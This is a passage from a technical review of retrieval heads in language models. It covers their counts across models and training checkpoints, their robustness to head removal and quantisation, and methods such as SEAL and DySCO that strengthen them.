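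Bayram counted retrieval heads in four models and found, averaged over three sets of test prompts, 37 in Llama-2, 49 in Llama-3.1, 60 in Qwen2.5 and 84 in OLMo-2. Repeated tests of the same model differed by at most nine heads, so the choice of prompts alone does not explain the larger gaps between models. Head width cannot explain them either, because all the heads in these models have 128 dimensions.

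Bayram tested whether the base of the rotary position embeddings, which developers raise to help models handle longer texts, explains why the models differ in their number of retrieval heads. The results didn't support the idea that a higher base prevents these heads from forming, since Llama-2 had the lowest base and the fewest retrieval heads. OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 also have the same base but very different counts. Sharing keys and values among heads doesn't explain the pattern either, because neither Llama-2 nor OLMo-2 does this, and they have the lowest and highest counts. The four models also differ in training data and tokenizer, so the cause remains unknown.

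### How much is chance?

Some of the variation between models may come from their random starting weights. In Tokui and colleagues' design with the widest heads, three runs of the same recipe produced 9, 4 and 6 retrieval heads out of 24 (17% to 38%). One or two heads change the percentage a lot when there are only 24, so the relative variation is probably smaller in a model with a thousand heads. Nobody seems to have tested this by training several models of that size.

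More retrieval heads did not mean better retrieval in these runs. The run with four retrieval heads scored 47.3 on RULER, while the run with nine scored 40.8. Among the models with the narrowest heads, the one with the most retrieval heads (also nine) scored lowest. Liang and colleagues found their correlation across stages of one training run, and it may not hold across separately trained models.

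*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* studies attention heads in language models trained from different random starting points. Heads in the middle layers varied most between runs, particularly in deeper models. Heads were more stable when the models were trained with weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small. Several detectors find many of their top retrieval heads in the middle layers, so retrieval heads may be among the less stable ones, though the study does not single them out. Xu's six small models, also trained from different starting points, had important heads in different layers.

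### When do retrieval heads appear?

Bayram examined 45 publicly released checkpoints of OLMo-2, which are versions of the model saved during training, from 84 billion to 3.9 trillion training tokens. The number of retrieval heads stayed near 100 for the first two trillion tokens, then rose quickly to between 300 and 449. Bayram concludes that retrieval heads form late and abruptly, but notes that the data come from a single training run.

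The earliest OLMo-2 checkpoint already had about 100 retrieval heads, more than the 87 in the final model, and Tokui and colleagues' small models had them after only 100 billion tokens. These figures don't support the claim that retrieval heads form late. At most, the OLMo-2 data show that many additional heads began to pass the test halfway through training.

The late checkpoints also have far more retrieval heads than the final model. Their 300 to 449 retrieval heads would be 29% to 44% of all heads, compared with 8.5% in the final model. Bayram doesn't explain the difference, and the paper's list of detection settings for each experiment leaves out the checkpoint runs.

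The checkpoints come from the first stage of OLMo-2's training, so the number may really have fallen if a later stage concentrated retrieval in fewer heads. But OLMo-2 would have had to lose more than two thirds of its retrieval heads in a short final stage, whereas Tokui and colleagues' models kept nearly all of theirs through further training.

The other possibility is that the checkpoint tests differed from the test of the final model. The difference would have to matter more than ordinary changes in text length, which moved OLMo-2's count only between 81 and 95. One late checkpoint fell back to the early level, with only 112 retrieval heads, while those around it had 300 to 400. This temporary drop could reflect a disturbance in training or a change in the test. For example, Bayram's procedure uses a fixed substitute text when the usual books are unavailable, and more heads might retrieve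 the needle from one text than from the other. The paper does not say whether this happened.

Until someone runs the same test on both the last of these checkpoints and the final model, the rise to 300 or more heads is weak evidence about how concentration develops during training.

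## What does concentration imply for the robustness of retrieval?

A model that retrieves with few heads can usually still retrieve after losing random heads, but it can fail badly if it loses those few. Neither result predicts how often the intact model will fail on a long or confusing text, because those failures happen with every head in place.

### Random loss and targeted loss

Suppose 50 of a model's 1,024 heads do all the retrieval. If an experimenter removes 50 heads at random, the average number of retrieval heads among them is

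50 × 50/1,024 ≈ 2.4

A targeted removal takes out all 50 retrieval heads. About 97% of random draws include five or fewer, and less than one in 10,000 includes ten or more.

| Heads removed at random | Retrieval heads lost, on average | Retrieval heads left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 | 47.6 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 45.1 |
| 205 | 10 | 40 |
| 512 | 25 | 25 |

A model that needs 45 of its 50 retrieval heads has almost no redundancy, but it would therefore pass about 97% of tests that remove 50 random heads, while a model that needs only five would pass all of them. The test can rule out that a model needs every retrieval head, because such a model would fail about 92% of the time. But removing even half of the retrieval heads at random would require removing about half of all the model's heads, and the general damage would make the result very hard to interpret.

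If the random heads come only from outside the detected set, as in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, removing them is a useful comparison for the targeted removal. But it provides no evidence about redundancy among the detected retrieval heads, because it leaves them all in place.

A better test of redundancy would remove random subsets of the retrieval heads. If the model still found the needle whichever 25 of the 50 were removed, any half would be enough. Experiments that remove the highest-scoring heads first can't show this, because the remaining heads are always the lowest-scoring ones.

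### When an intact model fails

Wu and colleagues also looked at errors that models made with no heads masked. When a model extracted the wrong fact, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text. When it invented an answer, the heads attended mostly to the first token of the prompt. The paper gives no counts for either pattern.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the activity of retrieval heads explains whether an answer is factual. The observation helps to distinguish between a model that reads the wrong passage and one that reads no passage, and these failures need different remedies. It is weaker evidence about what causes them.

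Part of the correlation follows from the definition of the retrieval score. An invented answer contains few tokens that a head could have copied from the needle, so the heads will score low whatever caused the error. The attention to the first token is more informative because it does not follow from the definition.

It is also unclear whether the retrieval heads' attention to the first token causes the wrong answer or results from it. In an example from Lee and colleagues, LongChat-7B was asked about the best thing to do in San Francisco and recommended a hilltop at Lands End instead of the sandwich in the needle. Once the model has written "Go to the top of the hill", nothing in the needle continues that sentence, so the heads may attend to the first token because the answer has already gone wrong. Alternatively, the heads may not have received usable information about the question from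 an earlier layer. An experimenter could test whether the heads are responsible by copying their outputs from a successful run into a failing one, before the first wrong word, and checking whether the answer improves.

Retrieval heads can also keep attending to the right place while the model fails. *DySCO* tested Qwen3-8B on a task where the model must trace a path through a long list of connections between points. At each step, only one connection is correct. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the QRHeads still ranked the correct connection in the top 5% by attention, but the attention it received fell sharply.

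The rank can stay the same while the amount falls because a head's attention weights must sum to one. Suppose a head weights the right token 1,000 times as heavily as each of n other tokens. Its share of the attention is then

1,000/(1,000 + n)

which is 50% when n is 1,000, 20% when n is 4,000 and 3% when n is 32,000. The right token ranks first every time, but the head's output contains less and less of it.

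However, the top 5% is a generous criterion for long lists. Among 1,000 connections, the correct one could rank below 49 wrong ones and still meet it. The result therefore shows that the heads retained useful information about where to look, but not that they singled out the right connection.

### Making the heads stronger

If a model fails because the signal from its retrieval heads is too weak, strengthening it should help. Lee and colleagues first tried this by hand in LongChat-7B, on texts of 31,000 tokens. They reduced output by 10% in all the heads whose individual removal had improved retrieval, which raised accuracy from 32% to 56%. Accuracy rose further when they also increased output by 10% in the heads whose removal had hurt retrieval.

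Their method, SEAL, learns these adjustments from 50 synthetic examples that have the same format as the task but random content, so the model cannot learn the answers from them. It multiplies each head's output by a learned number, or each of the head's output channels by its own learned number. Lee and colleagues then merge these numbers into the model's weights, so the change is permanent and does not vary by prompt.

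| Model and task | Tokens | Original | One scale per head | One scale per channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-7B, find a numbered line | 31,000 | 32 | 80 | 88 |
| Vicuna-13B, find a numbered line | 16,000 | 42 | 94 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, list the most common words | 32,000 | 2.6 | 95.8 | 99.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, list the most common words | 64,000 | 0.1 | 21.8 | 95.7 |

A thousand scaling factors can hardly contain a new retrieval mechanism, so the original models must already have been able to carry most of the necessary information. But this kind of spare capacity differs from redundancy. Suppose four heads each add 2 to the right answer's logit, and a wrong answer has a logit of 8.5. Strengthening the heads by 10% raises the right answer's logit from 8 to 8.8. The model now answers correctly, but it still needs all four heads, because three would add only 6.6.

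Some of the improvement may also have little to do with retrieval heads. Weakening the unhelpful heads by hand produced half the gain of learning a scale for every head. Adding one worked example to the prompt, without changing the model, raised LongChat's accuracy from 32% to 50%. Scales learned on one word-counting task helped with another, but not much with following a chain of variables. SEAL therefore seems to adapt the model to a type of task rather than to retrieval in general.

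*DySCO*, a method from February 2026, requires no training and adjusts attention while the model writes. Before each new token, it runs part of the model to see where the QRHeads attend, averages their attention and combines it with that of earlier steps. It then selects the smallest set of tokens that accounts for at least 95% or 97.5% of this attention, up to a maximum of 8,192. Finally, it runs the full model with more attention on those tokens in every head. If a head originally gives a selected token a weight of a, and all the selected tokens together a weight of A, the token's new weight is

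βa/(1 − A + βA)

where β, which is greater than 1, controls the strength of the adjustment. With β at 3, a token with 3% of a head's attention would rise to 7.5% if the selected tokens had 10% in total.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, including a control in which random heads select the tokens and a version that selects them only once, at the start.

| Task | Original | Random heads select | Retrieval heads select once | Retrieval heads select at each step |
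|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace a path (16,000 tokens) | 19 | 20 | 23 | 33 |
| LongBench v2 (64,000 tokens) | 43.4 | 47.0 | 47.5 | 51.2 |
| InfBench, multiple choice (128,000 tokens) | 61 | 63 | 64 | 66 |

In the path task, nearly all of the improvement depends on letting retrieval heads select the tokens. On LongBench v2, which tests reasoning over realistic documents, letting random heads select them produces almost half of the improvement. With 32,000 tokens of connections, the method raised Qwen3-8B's path score only from 1 to 2, although the larger Qwen3-32B improved from 21 to 33.

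These gains suggest that the retrieval heads often locate useful text that the model then fails to use fully. Since *DySCO* raises attention to this text in all heads, the extra information could come through heads that don't normally retrieve, or the retrieval heads could be passing on more. If other heads are responsible, they can read the passage once directed to it but may be unable to find it alone. An experimenter could separate these explanations by deleting the retrieval heads' outputs while still using their attention to direct the other heads.

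### Quantisation weakens many heads at once

Quantisation reduces the precision of a model's numbers to save memory and computation. With four bits, for example, each number can take at most 16 values. Unlike ablation, quantisation slightly disturbs every head. If 50 retrieval heads each add 0.2 to the right answer's logit, weakening all of them by 5% lowers that logit by 0.5, about as much as removing 50 random heads from the whole model would. A detector might still find the same 50 heads after quantisation.

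*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* found this kind of stability in OLMo-2. Its tests at 8-bit and 16-bit precision identified 91 retrieval heads in total, 86 of them at both precisions. But the comparison doesn't measure how well the model retrieves, and 8-bit quantisation is fairly mild.

Quantisation can make retrieval worse, particularly with longer inputs, according to *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025). *Compress and Forget* (2026) tested models on texts in which a value changes several times. With 4-bit quantisation, three models more often gave an earlier value instead of the latest. This resembles the wrong extractions that Wu and colleagues described, and might mean that retrieval heads attend to the outdated value. *Compress and Forget* traces the damage to the model's layers rather than the final step that produces the logits,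 but this result doesn't identify particular heads.

Measurements of attention averaged over all heads could easily miss problems in the retrieval heads. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) found that attention was nearly as focused at 4-bit precision as at 16-bit, but lost focus in every layer at 2-bit. Its measure of focus is an average over all heads, so a large change in the 5% that do retrieval would barely affect it.

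Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, come closest to tracking retrieval heads through quantisation. They quantised the inputs to every linear layer to 4 bits and asked models to recall one of 16 random key-value pairs from a short prompt. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell from 52% to 42%. They then restored the original outputs of selected heads, leaving the rest of the model quantised, and measured how much of the correct answer's lost log-probability this recovered.

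| Model | All heads | Loss recovered by restoring 30 heads | Heads among the top 12 that helped alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1,152 | 71% | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 74% | 1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 448 | 59% | 2 |

Most of the damage therefore passes through a few dozen heads, but restoring any one of them alone rarely helps. On a test of induction, though, between 7 and 11 of the top 12 heads helped when restored alone. Sathyanarayanan and Xu chose the heads by estimating how much restoring each one would improve the answer, so these are not necessarily the heads with the highest retrieval scores.

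They also tried a more practical repair, keeping the ten most important heads at 8 bits, which recovered between 23% and 34% of the lost retrieval performance. Protecting random heads instead recovered none of it in the two Qwen models, and in Llama it recovered about half as much as protecting the chosen heads. But none of these repairs measurably improved answers about long documents, so the benefit on short lists of random tokens may not carry over to ordinary use.

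Strengthening heads helped even without quantisation. Sathyanarayanan and Xu doubled the output of the 30 heads in Qwen3-4B that attended most to the answer. Accuracy rose from 42% to 54% in the quantised model and from 52% to 61% in the unquantised one. The unquantised model therefore also had some unused capacity, as SEAL's results suggest. Quadrupling the output reduced accuracy to about 2% in both models, so strengthening these heads can compensate for other damage only to a limited extent.

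Searches found no study that tracks retrieval heads through weight pruning, which deletes individual weights instead of whole heads. It is therefore unclear whether pruning tends to spare these heads or damages them more than others.

### What a short list of heads leaves out

An experimenter can use a list of heads to predict that retrieval will fail without being able to explain how the model retrieves. For example, if some heads locate a passage and others copy it, an experimenter who knew only the first group could predict the failure correctly but know nothing about how the model copies.

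The lists for Llama-3.1-8B seem to be incomplete in this way. When Zhang and colleagues removed the model's top 32 QRHeads, it failed the needle test almost completely. Removing the top 32 heads by copying score caused a much smaller drop, although that score comes from the needle test itself. The copying list therefore leaves out heads that matter for copying a needle. The QRHead list predicts the failure much better, but it leaves out 24 of the heads that most often attend to the word the model is about to write.

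Retrieval also depends on components that aren't heads, which even a complete list of heads would leave out. Tokui and colleagues link the advantage of wider heads partly to how well the embeddings and feed-forward layers adapt during training on long texts.

Even detailed measurements of the relevant heads may not predict which questions a model will get wrong. Sathyanarayanan and Xu took 64 heads in Qwen3-4B that attended to the correct answer and measured the margin by which each scored the right key above the highest-scoring wrong one. They expected the model to fail when quantisation error exceeded this margin. The margins explained almost none of the failures, and a version of the prediction with no fitted parameters gave a failure rate of 1%, when the actual rate was 37%. The study covered only one model, and its method ignored how the heads combine. But a monitor that checked each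 of these heads separately would have missed most of the model's errors.
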